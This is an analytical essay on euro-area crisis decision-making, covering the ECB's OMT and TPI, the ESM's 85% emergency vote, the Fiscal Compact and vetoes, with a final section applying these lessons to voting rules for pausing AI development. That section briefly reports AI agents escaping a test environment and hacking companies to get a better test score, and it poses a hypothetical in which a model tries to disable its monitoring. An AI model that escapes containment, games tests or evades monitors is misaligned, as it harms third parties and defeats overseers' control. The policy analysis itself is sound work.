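Krishnamurthy and colleagues separated default risk, redenomination risk and segmentation by comparing different bonds from the same country. If Spain left the euro, it could convert bonds issued under Spanish law into a new currency, but not its dollar bonds issued under foreign law. The extra yield on the dollar bonds therefore reflects only the risk of default. Spanish companies' euro bonds under Spanish law would be converted too, so their yields help show how much investors feared redenomination. The researchers attributed the part of the government's yield that neither risk explains to segmentation.

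| Share of the fall in yields | Default risk | Redenomination risk | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Spain | 42% | 15% | 43% |
| Portugal | 40% | 24% | 36% |

The ECB had justified its scheme mainly as a response to fear of a break-up, yet this fear accounted for the smallest part of the effect in all three countries. However, the figures cover the SMP and OMT together, and the fear may have mattered more in 2012 than in 2010. Bank of Italy economists had estimated that it explained much of Italy's high spread in August 2012. Some of the bonds Krishnamurthy and colleagues used were also rarely traded, so their prices could lag behind the news.

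Share prices suggest that investors expected wider benefits. They rose by about 13% on average across EU markets in response to the OMT announcements, compared with 4% for the SMP. Krishnamurthy and colleagues put the total gain from the two programmes at around €1 trillion, and the maximum cost to taxpayers in the stronger countries at €275 billion. These estimates are simple calculations from changes in share and bond prices, which can overshoot.

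### The governments' part

Draghi's pledge still depended on governments, though it is often described as the moment when the ECB saved the euro by itself. When a reporter asked whether the ECB's scheme would be ready before Spain had to refinance a large amount of debt in October, he said that was now up to Spain and the other governments. Spain's existing programme covered only its banks and did not qualify.

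Because OMT required a programme, the veto returned in what Schoeller calls an indirect form. EUobserver described the condition as a German demand, so the majority had taken some account of Germany's objections. In 2014 Wolfgang Schäuble, the German finance minister, said that Germany would not approve the kind of programme OMT required. If investors had believed in 2012 that he would refuse Italy or Spain a programme, the ECB's offer would have been worth little.

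They had reason to think otherwise. In November 2011 Merkel's party had accepted the ECB's bond purchases as a last resort, according to a column on VoxEU. On 27 July 2012, the day after the London speech, she and the new French president, François Hollande, jointly said they were determined to do everything to protect the euro area. Two-year yields fell that day by another 24 basis points in Italy and 43 in Spain. Altavilla and colleagues' study includes both days in the same window, so it attributes the fall on both days to Draghi.

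Schoeller found that the German, Austrian and Dutch governments initially opposed the scheme. The ECB had discussed possible solutions with governments beforehand, especially Germany's, but had not told them what it would announce or when. Once Draghi had spoken and yields had fallen, open opposition would have pushed yields up again and increased the danger to everyone, so the sceptics "decided not to be vocal", as one of Schoeller's interviewees put it.

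The pledge also spared Merkel a Bundestag vote on a huge loan to Italy or Spain. She could support it as the decision of an independent central bank, while Weidmann spoke for the many Germans who opposed it. He could vote against OMT knowing it would pass. Under unanimity, a vote against it would have blocked it, and he might have abstained or accepted it in return for stricter terms, since he would have been responsible for the consequences of a refusal.

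The ESM, the euro area's rescue fund, gives the governments more of the credit. Its *Epilogue* quotes the Greek central banker Yannis Stournaras as saying that "three things saved the euro zone": the rescue funds, Draghi's pledge and the hard decisions of the borrowing governments. The ESM has an interest in this view, but the design of OMT supports part of it. OMT purchases had to be attached to a rescue-fund programme, and the ESM did not open until October 2012.

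### Why the ECB waited

In 2010, the ECB could have decided by majority vote to offer unlimited bond purchases, but it did not vote on OMT until 28 months after its first bond purchases.

Henning (2014) argues in *The ECB to the Rescue* that the ECB used the crisis to obtain commitments from governments on economic reform and on the euro area's institutions. If it had calmed the markets early, governments would have had less reason to make painful decisions. His later *The ECB as a Strategic Actor* explains that the ECB could not agree on an exchange with governments in advance, as a central bank might with a single treasury, because the euro area's governments were too divided to negotiate as one. Henning thinks the ECB's use of such tactics largely explains why it responded differently from the US and British central banks.

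Others described the same tactic at the time or soon afterwards. The 2011 VoxEU column argued that if the ECB had held Italy's ten-year yield at 5%, Silvio Berlusconi would still have been prime minister. In a passage that Georgiou quotes, the journalist Neil Irwin wrote that Jean-Claude Trichet had decided to "sit back and let the markets do their job".

The dates fit this account. The ECB started the SMP hours after ministers had agreed on the EFSF, made the first three-year loans the month leaders agreed on the Fiscal Compact, and announced OMT after leaders had promised a common bank supervisor. But the dates would also fit if market panics had forced both the governments and the ECB to act. When a reporter asked Draghi what had changed since July, he said the crisis had got worse and mentioned a sudden rise in short-term yields, which he called "ominous".

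Schoeller offers a different motive for the delay. He thinks the ECB did not want to lead, because acting would draw it into politics and put its independence at risk. In his account, it waited for governments to solve the problem and moved only when its own survival was in danger. In his version of the game of chicken, the ECB had the most to lose, since the member states would survive the end of the euro and the ECB would not. Of the benefits of acting that the most closely involved ECB officials mentioned, 86% concerned effectiveness or survival. But they were speaking some years later, and would probably not have said that the ECB used the crisis to put pressure on elected governments, even if it had.

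In both accounts, the governments' slow decisions helped cause the ECB's delay. Henning argues that the ECB was waiting for commitments that many governments had to agree on, while Schoeller argues that it hoped governments would make its help unnecessary. Majority voting let the ECB override Weidmann in September 2012, but it did not make the ECB act early.

### Challenges in court

Peter Gauweiler, a member of parliament from the Bavarian sister party of Merkel's CDU, challenged OMT in Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, as did Die Linke and others. They argued that the ECB was making economic policy, which the treaties leave to governments, and was financing states in breach of Article 123.

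In January 2014 most of the judges agreed that the scheme probably exceeded the ECB's powers. Before ruling, they asked the EU's Court of Justice to interpret the treaties, the first time the German court had made such a request. The Court of Justice upheld OMT in June 2015. It accepted that the scheme was monetary policy, even if it also affected government finances. It also found no breach of Article 123, provided that the ECB did not buy in a way that let investors count on it to buy newly issued bonds.

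The German court rejected the complaints in June 2016 but set conditions for the Bundesbank's participation. For instance, the ECB would have to wait some time after a bond was issued before buying it, and limit the volume of purchases from the outset. The volume condition was hard to reconcile with an offer that had worked because it had no preset limit. Nobody had to resolve the conflict, because no country had asked for the purchases.

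### Who could hold the ECB to account?

At the September press conference, a reporter asked Draghi what democratic authority he had to declare the euro irreversible. He replied that preserving the euro fell within the ECB's mandate. The member states had all ratified the treaty that gave the ECB this mandate, but they had not expected the bank to decide whether the currency survived.

Schoeller thinks that elected governments should have made this decision, because voters could hold them responsible for it. An official at the German finance ministry told him that it belonged with the EU's finance ministers. The same objection applies to the ECB's influence over budgets, because it helped monitor the reforms that borrowing countries had to carry out, but their voters could not remove its officials. The purchases also bypassed a safeguard for lenders, since the Bundestag had to approve Germany's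 rescue loans but had no vote on losses the Bundesbank might make on Italian bonds.

Linking OMT to a rescue programme partly met this objection, since elected governments had to approve the programme first. It also meant that the ECB could not act on its own judgement alone, which one of Schoeller's interviewees considered a loss of independence. According to Crooked Timber, the governments' disputes had left a vacuum that drew in the ECB, which had not planned to take power. One ECB official told Schoeller that few people there were happy about its new role and mentioned "the risk of mission creep and lack of legitimacy".

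### What the pledge did not fix

OMT made it cheaper for Italy and Spain to borrow, but did not reduce what they already owed. In September 2012 ECB staff expected the euro area's economy to shrink that year. Draghi agreed with a reporter that high yields partly reflected real weaknesses, and said the purchases could not work unless governments dealt with those weaknesses. Lower yields also gave governments less reason to hurry, a moral hazard risk that many of Schoeller's interviewees mentioned.

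The pledge did little for Greece, which could not borrow from investors. Countries already in a full loan programme would qualify only when they were regaining access to the bond market. In 2015 Greece needed a third rescue and again had to negotiate with all the other members.

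## How did the euro area get round the veto, and did the new rules work?

From late 2011, governments found several ways to act without every member's consent. The treaty founding the ESM, the permanent rescue fund, allowed emergency loans by an 85% vote and could take effect before every country had ratified it. A separate budget treaty did not need Britain's consent, and a new voting rule made it harder for ministers to reject fines. Both treaties took effect, but the emergency vote seems never to have been used, and no country had paid a fine for its deficit by the time the EU rewrote its budget rules in 2024.

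### Loans by an 85% vote

The first ESM treaty, signed in July 2011, required "mutual agreement" for every loan. This meant unanimity among the members taking part in a vote, so a member could abstain without blocking a decision. The text published by the Dutch government's official publications service had no faster procedure for emergencies. Leaders added one on 9 December 2011. Benjamin Angel of the European Commission recalled in the ESM's official history that it took "several attempts" to remove the unanimity rule.

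Under the revised *Treaty Establishing the European Stability Mechanism* (2012), an emergency loan takes four steps:

1. A country asks the ESM for help.
2. The Commission and the ECB both conclude that failing to act urgently would threaten the economic and financial sustainability of the euro area.
3. The members' finance ministers vote on the loan and its conditions. Votes are proportional to each country's share of the ESM's capital, and 85% of the votes cast are enough.
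4. The ESM moves some of its own money into an emergency reserve fund, to cover possible losses on the loan.

Opponents need more than 15% of the votes cast to block the loan. The table adds up the capital shares in the annex to the 2012 treaty and in the ESM's *Treaty Establishing the European Stability Mechanism* (2026), the version that includes Bulgaria, the 21st member. Its totals apply if every member votes.

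| Countries voting no | Share in 2012 | Share in 2026 | Can they block the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 27.1% | 26.5% | Yes |
| France | 20.4% | 19.9% | Yes |
| Italy | 17.9% | 17.5% | Yes |
| Spain | 11.9% | 11.6% | No |
| Finland and Slovakia | 2.6% | 2.7% | No |
| Netherlands, Austria and Finland | 10.3% | 10.1% | No |
| The same three with Belgium and Slovakia | 14.6% | 14.4% | No |
| The same five with Slovenia | 15.03% | 14.88% | In 2012 but not in 2026 |

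Members lose their votes only if they fail to pay what they owe the fund, so a country can vote for its own loan. If Italy had requested one, it could have cast almost 18% of the votes in favour.

Small countries may have kept another way to stop a vote. The treaty requires two-thirds of the members to be present for any decision, which meant 12 of the 17 in 2012. If the six smallest had stayed away, the other 11 could not have decided anything, even though they held 98% of the capital.

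The emergency reserve requires no new money from governments, and the treaty does not specify its size. Moving the money back requires mutual agreement, so a country that lost the vote could insist on keeping the reserve. But the reserve consists of money that all members have paid in or that the ESM has earned for them. If the ESM lost €10 billion on an emergency loan, Finland's share would be about €180 million, even if it had voted against the loan.

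The emergency vote covers the loan, its conditions and its instalments. Raising the ESM's capital or its lending limit still requires mutual agreement. A majority can therefore lend money that the other members have already promised, but it needs their agreement to increase what they have promised.

### What small countries gave up

Finland's finance minister, Jutta Urpilainen, called the plan for majority voting "alarming" two days before leaders agreed to it, according to EUobserver's *Finland objects to loss of veto over EU bail-outs*. Her government had said its future support depended on unanimity. The Irish Times' *EU deal faces hurdles in Finland and Denmark* reported that Prime Minister Jyrki Katainen accepted the 85% rule anyway, subject to his parliament's approval, and that the rule split his coalition.

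The Finnish parliament's Constitutional Law Committee declared the proposed rule incompatible with Finnish law. Kerppola (2011) noted that some experts doubted this, because Finland had never insisted on unanimity at the IMF.

According to Leino and Salminen's *The Euro Crisis and Its Constitutional Consequences for Finland* (2013), the committee worried most that a majority could increase Finland's liabilities above the treaty's maximum. The negotiators met this objection by limiting both the liabilities and the situations in which the emergency vote could apply. Parliament then approved the treaty by its ordinary procedure. Leino and Salminen see the dispute as a sign of lost trust, since Finland had traditionally sought influence in the EU by taking part in decisions rather than blocking them.

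Estonia's Chancellor of Justice, who checks whether laws are constitutional, challenged the emergency vote in court. Estonia had 0.186% of the votes but might have to pay up to €1.3 billion, about 8.5% of its annual output. The chancellor argued that parliament would lose control of the budget if other countries could lend this money without Estonia's consent. The government replied that Estonia was very unlikely to have to pay the full sum, and that the EFSF had already shown the drawbacks of unanimity.

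Estonia's Supreme Court upheld the European Stability Mechanism treaty in July 2012 by ten votes to nine. Ginter (2013), in *Constitutionality of the European Stability Mechanism in Estonia*, reports that ten of the 19 judges wrote dissenting opinions, including one who had voted with the majority, and that most of the criticism was about the rush.

Wolfgang Schäuble, the German finance minister, defended Germany's veto in the ESM's history by saying that somebody had to take responsibility for the sums involved, "namely the taxpayers in the member states, including the Germans". But Germany's maximum payment, €190 billion, was about 7% of its annual output, a smaller share than Estonia's. By that measure, Estonia had at least as strong a claim to a veto, though the ESM could operate without Estonia's money.

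### Opening without the last country

The July 2011 treaty would have taken effect once countries with 95% of the capital had ratified it, so Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands could each have held up the fund alone. The 2012 version lowered the threshold to 90%, which meant the Netherlands could no longer do so, but the other four still could.

If some members had not ratified in time, the ESM would have opened without their capital, with up to €70 billion less than the planned €700 billion. Only Estonia ratified after Germany, six days later, so the lower threshold saved almost no time. It may still have prevented some delay, because a small country that held out could not have stopped the others from starting.

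### A budget treaty without Britain

Before the December 2011 summit, Chancellor Merkel and President Sarkozy wanted to write stricter budget rules into the EU treaties, which required the consent of all 27 governments. In return for Britain's consent, Prime Minister David Cameron demanded safeguards for its financial industry, including a veto over some financial regulation. The other governments refused, and he blocked the change. They were in a hurry. Borrowing costs in Italy, Spain and Belgium had come close to the levels that forced Greece, Ireland and Portugal to seek help, the European Policy Centre noted in an analysis written just after the summit.

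The other governments put the budget rules in a separate treaty, the Fiscal Compact. Twenty-five of the 27 EU countries signed it in March 2012, while Britain and the Czech Republic stayed out. It needed ratification by only 12 of the 17 euro members, so no country could block it alone. It took effect in January 2013.

Euro members also had a strong reason to ratify, because from March 2013 the ESM could grant new loans only to countries that had done so. Ireland could have rejected the treaty in its May 2012 referendum, but it would then have lost access to a possible second rescue. Voters approved the treaty by 60% to 40%.

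Because the Fiscal Compact was outside the EU treaties, it bound only the countries that ratified it and could not override EU law. It also relied on EU institutions such as the Court of Justice, which could fine a country that failed to write the balanced-budget rule into its own law. Cameron at first questioned whether the other countries could use EU institutions in this way.

### Fines that stand unless ministers reject them

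EU budget laws that took effect in December 2011 introduced fines of 0.2% of annual output for euro members that failed to correct an excessive deficit. The fines are decided by reversed voting, which means that the Commission's proposal for a fine stands unless ministers reject it by qualified majority within ten days. Ministers had passed the laws by ordinary qualified majority.

If the ministers have 100 votes and a qualified majority is 74, countries with 27 votes can stop a fine under ordinary voting by refusing to support it. Under reversed voting, the same countries can save the fine, because the others have only 73 votes to reject it. A minister who abstains also helps the Commission under this rule, since an abstention doesn't count towards the 74 votes needed for rejection.

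If the Commission had proposed to fine Spain when the rule began, the other euro members would have had 186 votes, with 138 needed for a qualified majority. France and Italy together had 58 votes, enough to block the fine under ordinary voting. Under reversed voting, Germany, the Netherlands and Finland could have upheld the fine with their 49 votes, exactly the number needed to prevent a qualified majority from rejecting it.

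In 2013, Leino and Salminen described the new penalties as "more or less automatic". Three years later, ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. At the standard rate, Spain would have owed about €2 billion and Portugal about €350 million. But the Commission could recommend a smaller fine or none. It recommended none, and ministers agreed in August 2016.

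Reversed voting made it harder for ministers to protect one another, but the Commission still had to propose the fine. It had political reasons not to, since it needed governments' cooperation on other matters. When asked in 2016 why the Commission had given France more time to reduce its deficit, its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, replied "because it is France". The EU's 2024 reform cut the fine to at most 0.05% of output every six months, partly because smaller fines seemed more likely to be imposed.

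### The emergency vote that nobody used

Angel says in the ESM's 2019 history that "we haven't used" the emergency procedure. The ESM has lent to three countries: Spain in 2012, Cyprus in 2013 and Greece in 2015. Ministers approved all three programmes by mutual agreement. The ESM has not started another loan programme since then, so there has been little occasion to use the procedure.

A dispute in the summer of 2012 may explain why ministers kept seeking consensus. After the June summit, RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that leaders had agreed to let the rescue funds buy bonds to calm markets. But according to Finland Abroad's *Finland's stance on secondary market operations communicated already at Euro area summit*, the leaders had reached no consensus on buying bonds from investors, and Finland was among those opposed. RTÉ thought such purchases unlikely because they would require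 unanimity and the Netherlands also opposed them.

Agence Europe's *Finnish opposition will not veto ESM debt purchase* (2012) pointed out that, in an emergency vote, the other members could have outvoted Finland, the Netherlands and Austria together. But the Commission said that all 17 members would have to approve any debt purchase by the ESM. The Finnish government then promised not to veto purchases for countries that had kept their budget commitments. Even in an emergency, Germany could not have voted for purchases without the Bundestag's approval.

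Schäuble thought unanimity made rescues easier to defend. He said that some smaller members had found it very hard to justify the Greek loans to their voters, and that support from all members met at least one precondition for a programme's political acceptance. Outvoting Finland might have got one loan approved but made Finland less cooperative on later decisions that required unanimity, such as raising the ESM's capital.

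EU governments have often hesitated to outvote one another even where the treaties allow it. In 1965 France boycotted meetings of the Council, partly to prevent majority voting from starting the next year. The dispute ended with the Luxembourg Compromise, which left unresolved whether a country could be outvoted on matters it considered vital. *Not Dead Yet* describes a resulting informal practice in which some governments support any member that says a vital interest is at stake. They rarely do so, and other governments have always disputed the practice.

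In December 2017 the Commission proposed replacing the ESM with a European Monetary Fund that would normally approve loans with 85% of the votes. According to a summary published by the Dutch Senate, the proposal relied on Article 352 of the EU treaty, which requires unanimity. Governments chose to amend the ESM treaty instead and kept mutual agreement as the normal rule for loans.

The EU also used an older majority rule to help Greece in 2015. Greece had to repay bonds held by the ECB in July, before the ESM could complete a new loan. Ministers therefore lent Greece €7.2 billion for three months from the EU scheme they had set up under Article 122 in May 2010. Britain objected that leaders had agreed in 2010 not to use the article for euro rescues again. Ministers overcame the objection by protecting countries outside the euro against losses.

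### Italy and the revised treaty

The governments signed the amended ESM treaty in early 2021. It would let the ESM lend to the EU's bank resolution fund, which banks pay into and which covers some of the cost of winding up failing banks. Every ESM member has to ratify the treaty, and in December 2023 the lower house of Italy's parliament rejected it by 184 votes to 72.

On 9 November 2026, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Mes* reported that Italy was still the only member that had not ratified the treaty and showed no sign of intending to. Even Bulgaria, which joined the ESM only in June 2026, had ratified it. Pierre Gramegna, the ESM's managing director, again called on Italy to ratify it.

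The 90% threshold governments had used to open the ESM would not have solved this problem, because Italy holds 17.5% of the capital. Governments would have needed a threshold of about 82% to go ahead without Italy.

Italy is also under little pressure to ratify the amendment, because the existing fund can operate without it. In June 2026 the Eurogroup's president, Kyriakos Pierrakakis, called Italy's refusal a missed opportunity for Europe but added that the ESM could still play its role under the existing treaty, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported. The delay would matter more if a large bank failed and the resolution fund ran short of money.

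### Bond purchases without a rescue programme

Bond purchases under OMT required a rescue programme, which any government could veto. In June 2022, as the ECB prepared to raise interest rates, the spread between Italian and German government bond yields reached about 240 basis points. On 21 July the Governing Council unanimously approved the Transmission Protection Instrument (TPI), which allows the ECB to buy a country's bonds without a rescue programme.

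Under the TPI, the ECB can buy bonds with one to ten years left to run if a country's borrowing costs rise more than its economic situation justifies. It sets no limit in advance. To decide whether a country qualifies, the Governing Council considers four conditions:

- The country complies with the EU's budget rules.
- Its economy has no severe imbalances, or it is correcting them as the EU has recommended.
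- Its debt is sustainable.
- It keeps the reform promises it made in return for EU recovery money and follows the Commission's main budget recommendations.

No finance minister can veto the purchases. Governments have some indirect influence, since they decide by qualified majority whether a country has broken the EU's budget rules. France has been under an excessive deficit procedure since 2024, but this would exclude it from the TPI only if ministers also found that it had failed to take effective action.

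The ECB gained this freedom by taking on a more political task. It has to judge whether investors are panicking or have good reason to avoid a country's bonds, and whether an elected government's policies are sound enough to justify its help. It could try to avoid a confrontation by applying the conditions loosely, but that would increase moral hazard.

The ECB bought nothing under the TPI in its first three years, and Italy's spread had fallen below 100 basis points by mid-2025. The TPI's contribution is hard to judge because Italy's public finances also improved over this period. The initial market reaction is weak evidence because Mario Draghi resigned as Italy's prime minister on the day the ECB announced the TPI.

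### Frozen Russian money

The EU used Article 122 again in December 2025, this time so that no single government could veto the freeze on Russian money. EU governments had frozen about €210 billion belonging to Russia's central bank after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The freeze was part of the EU's sanctions, which all 27 governments had to renew every six months. Hungary, which was friendly to Russia, could have released the money by refusing to renew them.

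On 12 December the Council made the freeze indefinite by qualified majority. It relied on a part of Article 122 that allows measures "appropriate to the economic situation", arguing that returning the money would help Russia continue the war and so harm the EU's economy. Hungary and Slovakia voted against it. Blocking it would have required at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population, and these two had about 3%.

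Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister, called the decision unlawful. The treaties require unanimity for most foreign policy, and in his view the other governments had used an economic clause, Article 122, to avoid that requirement. The European Parliament, which has no vote under Article 122, had sued the Council in August 2025 for using it to set up €150 billion of defence loans. Belgium, Bulgaria, Italy and Malta voted for the indefinite freeze but stated that this did not commit them to using the money.

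Leaders met the following week to discuss lending the money to Ukraine. Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels, held most of it, and Belgium feared having to repay Russia if a court ruled against the loan. Belgium demanded uncapped guarantees from the other members. They might have been able to outvote Belgium, but they did not try.

They agreed instead that the EU would borrow €90 billion for Ukraine on the markets. Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic would bear none of the cost, under a procedure that allows at least nine members to use the EU's institutions for a project without the rest. But the EU's budget would guarantee the borrowing, which required a unanimous change to the law on its long-term budget, so each of the three could still veto the loan.

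## What does the case suggest for agreements among AI developers or states?

In the second half of 2026, AI companies and governments often discussed slowing AI development, but said little about how they would vote on it. In the euro area, the effect of a veto depended on what happened if members failed to agree, and the same would be true of an agreement to pause. One developer's refusal would keep development going if starting a pause required unanimity, but would prolong the pause if ending it required unanimity.

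### Limits without a vote

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its autonomous AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies to get a better score on a test. The incident, described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), made a slowdown in AI development a respectable subject in the industry. That month, Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported on a statement in which staff and senior executives asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, but did not call for a pause. According to The Decoder, the statement said that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that no tools for coordinating yet existed.

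In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the access of an employee, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

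OpenAI's plan followed on 30 November. *People must remain in control of the future*, by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable "superintelligence" may become relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or specify what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, wrote that this amounted to "saying there are no limits".

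The proposal built on an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to which Jared Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. As Kaplan describes the idea, developers could "each adopt" common limits and promise not to cross one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Because these promises are separate, they need no vote, and no developer can veto another's. But each developer would apparently also judge for itself whether it had met the condition.

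The Paris Call, which governments and companies signed on 9 November, has no voting rule either. In the text, published as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to be able to shut down their models, including during training. The signatories agree to develop common evaluation methods and share information about serious incidents. On joint decisions, they agree only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

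The list of signatories to the Paris call was still changing as governments published it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments and ten companies. The Dutch government's version, published the next day, added Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but dropped the company Sakana AI. Neither list included the United States, China, Google or Meta. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports the view of the French group CeSIA that the text lacks teeth. Governments and companies have little reason to hold out against a text with few obligations, so the ease of signing this one is weak evidence of how hard it would be to agree on a binding limit.

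Only one of the 2026 proposals clearly names a decision-maker. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require developers to assess the risks of new models and let outsiders test them. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, and developers would have no vote in the decision.

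States have written detailed voting rules for a strategic technology before. Intelsat, a consortium founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, gave its members votes in proportion to their investment. The American member held more than half the votes at first. Under the treaty in force from 1973, no member could cast more than 40%. An important decision needed the support of either four board members with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the board members, however small their share of the votes. The United States could therefore block a proposal unless nearly every other board member supported it.

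### What the two cases have in common

A few large members dominated the euro area's decisions. Germany, France and Italy held 65% of the ESM's capital, and little could happen without them. A handful of companies likewise train the most capable AI models. France and Germany often settled a text before the others saw it. OpenAI and Anthropic had begun something similar in public by December 2026, when each published measurements of its own models. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs a third developer, both responded favourably to Amodei's September plan.

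General approval of that kind is easy to give. The Decoder noted that the signatories of the July statement disagreed with one another, and The Information's *OpenAI's ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would have difficulty getting all the leading developers to agree. Euro area leaders also endorsed "determined and coordinated action" in February 2010, 80 days before they agreed on a loan.

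Whoever signs an AI agreement may need approval at home. A chief executive answers to a board and investors. A US president needs two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, so 34 senators could block one, as the Slovak parliament at first blocked changes to the euro area's temporary rescue fund in October 2011. Those changes took effect 89 days after the summit that agreed them. Amodei suggests waiting 60 to 90 days between building a much better model and using it to develop the next one. Under a rule like that, a similar delay in ratification could last as long as a whole step in AI development. The first ESM treaty was out of date before it could take effect, and the same could happen to an AI agreement that sets a limit as a test score.

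The third resemblance is that holding out can be rewarded. Finland got collateral for its loans to Greece because the other states needed its consent. A developer whose consent is indispensable could ask for a looser limit, a later start or an exemption for an AI model it has nearly finished. In the bargaining model in which negotiators try to commit themselves to demands they cannot then lower, five players who each succeed half the time have only a 19% chance of agreeing in any round. Developers can make such commitments too, for example by promising investors a new AI model by a certain date.

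OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". A company that has paused has good reason to want other developers to accept the same disadvantage, but they have good reason to wait while it pauses first.

### What the euro area had and AI developers lack

Euro area governments could see the cost of waiting every day in the bond market, and they knew when Greece would run out of money. AI risk has no daily price or repayment date. Accidents provide some information, but they are irregular and often involve systems weaker than the ones people fear. Amodei wrote in September that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over much of the internet. Even developers who believed him had no fixed deadline for agreement, whereas the finance ministers meeting on the night of 9 May 2010 had to agree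 by morning. Pressure from financial markets may even discourage agreement on AI. Karpf points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive argued for slowing down.

Investors who feared that a euro area government would default could help cause the default by selling its bonds and driving up its borrowing costs. Public worry about an AI model does not make the model more dangerous, so AI developers have less reason than those governments did to fear announcing a problem, though they may still lose customers.

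The ECB's Governing Council could carry out what it voted for by creating money. Nobody in AI has a comparable power. If a council of AI developers voted to stop a training run, the developer concerned would have to switch off its computers, or a government would have to make it do so. A government can compel a developer only within its own borders.

Developers can also gain from one another's restraint, so their problem differs from a dispute over how to share the bill for a rescue. Suppose two developers each get 60 if both pause and 40 if neither does, because racing makes an accident more likely. If only one pauses, it gets 20 and the other gets 80. Each does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and get 40. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline. A vote does not solve it, because a developer gains most by voting for a pause and then secretly continuing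 while the other obeys. Inspectors might solve it by detecting a developer that continues.

If racing alone is also dangerous for the racer, so that a developer that continues alone can expect only 55 instead of 80, it would rather pause, provided it can trust the other to do the same. Beliefs about the size of the risk therefore matter at least as much as the voting rule. Euro governments mostly agreed that a collapse would be terrible for them, whereas AI developers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how much a pause would help.

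A government that disliked a rescue could not easily leave the euro. Leaving a voluntary agreement among AI companies would be much easier, and states can withdraw from many treaties. An outvoted member that can leave without losing much has a veto in practice, even under majority voting, so unanimity is sometimes the only rule that states will obey. Majority voting among developers would work only if members lost more by leaving than by accepting decisions they had voted against, for instance because governments refused to buy from companies outside the agreement.

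Finally, rivals who agree to hold back their products risk breaking competition law, which exists partly to stop companies from restricting supply together. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Euro governments faced a similar legal obstacle in the no-bailout clause. Legal caution may be one reason developers have preferred promises that each can make alone.

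Competition law also protects the public from a cartel that presents itself as a safety measure. A shared limit on capabilities could preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when it takes effect. Karpf agrees with Amodei that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially because he thinks Anthropic is winning.

### Five developers and one refusal

Suppose five developers train all the most capable models. Evaluators find that one model has tried to disable its monitoring, and the developers have to decide whether to stop training stronger models.

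Developers voting on whether to pause can err by ignoring a real danger or by pausing for a false alarm. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and that each developer has a 90% chance of voting to pause if it is and a 20% chance if it is not. Suppose also that ignoring a real danger costs $300 billion on average, in line with the "hundreds of billions of dollars" of damage that Amodei fears from a swarm of agents, and that a needless three-month pause costs $30 billion.

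| Votes needed to pause | Chance of ignoring a real danger | Chance of pausing for a false alarm | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 0.03% | $12.3 billion |
| 4 | 8% | 0.7% | $2.6 billion |
| 3 | 0.9% | 6% | $1.8 billion |
| 2 | 0.05% | 26% | $7.1 billion |
| 1 | 0.001% | 67% | $18.2 billion |

The last column is each chance multiplied by its cost and by how often that situation arises. When all five votes are needed, for example, the developers ignore a real danger 41% of the time, which costs 0.1 × 0.41 × $300 billion, or about $12.3 billion. False alarms add almost nothing.

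In this example, a simple majority is best, and unanimity is nearly seven times as expensive. The best rule depends on the costs. If a needless pause cost $90 billion, requiring four votes to pause would be better. If ignoring a real danger cost $9 trillion, two votes should be enough to pause.

The figures in the table also depend on the developers judging independently and voting honestly. If they all rely on the same flawed test, they will be wrong together, and the voting rule will make little difference. A developer that expects to win the race may vote against any pause, in which case a unanimity rule never produces one. The other four would still approve a pause for a real danger 66% of the time if four votes were enough, and 95% of the time if three were enough.

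Now suppose that a pause has already begun and lasts until all five developers agree to end it. Once they have fixed the problem, each has a 90% chance of agreeing in any given month. All five agree in 59% of months, so they wait 1.7 months on average, compared with about one month if three votes were enough. At $10 billion a month, unanimity costs an extra $7 billion. But it also makes restarting too early much less likely. If the repair has failed and each developer has a 30% chance of wrongly believing that it worked, all five will vote to restart 0.2% of the time, compared with 16% for at least three.

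That protection is worth having if members vote honestly. But a developer that has fallen behind may lose little from a long pause and could demand a share of the leaders' technology in return for agreeing to end it.

The two mistakes also cause different kinds of damage. A needless pause delays whatever good the models would have done. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A pause may also let competitors outside the agreement catch up. An ignored danger may do damage that no later vote can undo, which is an argument for making it easier to stop than to continue. The argument is weaker if a temporary pause is likely to become permanent.

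In December 2025, the EU made its freeze on Russian central bank money indefinite, so that the freeze would continue by default and Hungary could no longer end it by refusing to renew it.

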